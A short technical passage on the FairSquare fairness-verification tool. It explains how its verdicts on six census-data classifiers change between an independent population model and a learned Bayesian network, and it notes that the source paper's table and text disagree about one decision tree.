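The population models in the FairSquare tests came from real data, but the verdicts still depended on the model. FairSquare found six classifiers fair when the variables were independent but unfair under the first Bayesian network learned from the same census records. (For one of the six, a decision tree with 44 conditions, the paper's table lists the unfair verdict, but its text says that the tool reached no verdict.) In the independent model, sex is unrelated to every other feature, so any classifier that does not use sex passes.

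Enumeration makes it easier to test how much the answer depends on the assumed input density, because the polytopes stay the same when the density changes and only the integrals have to be recomputed.
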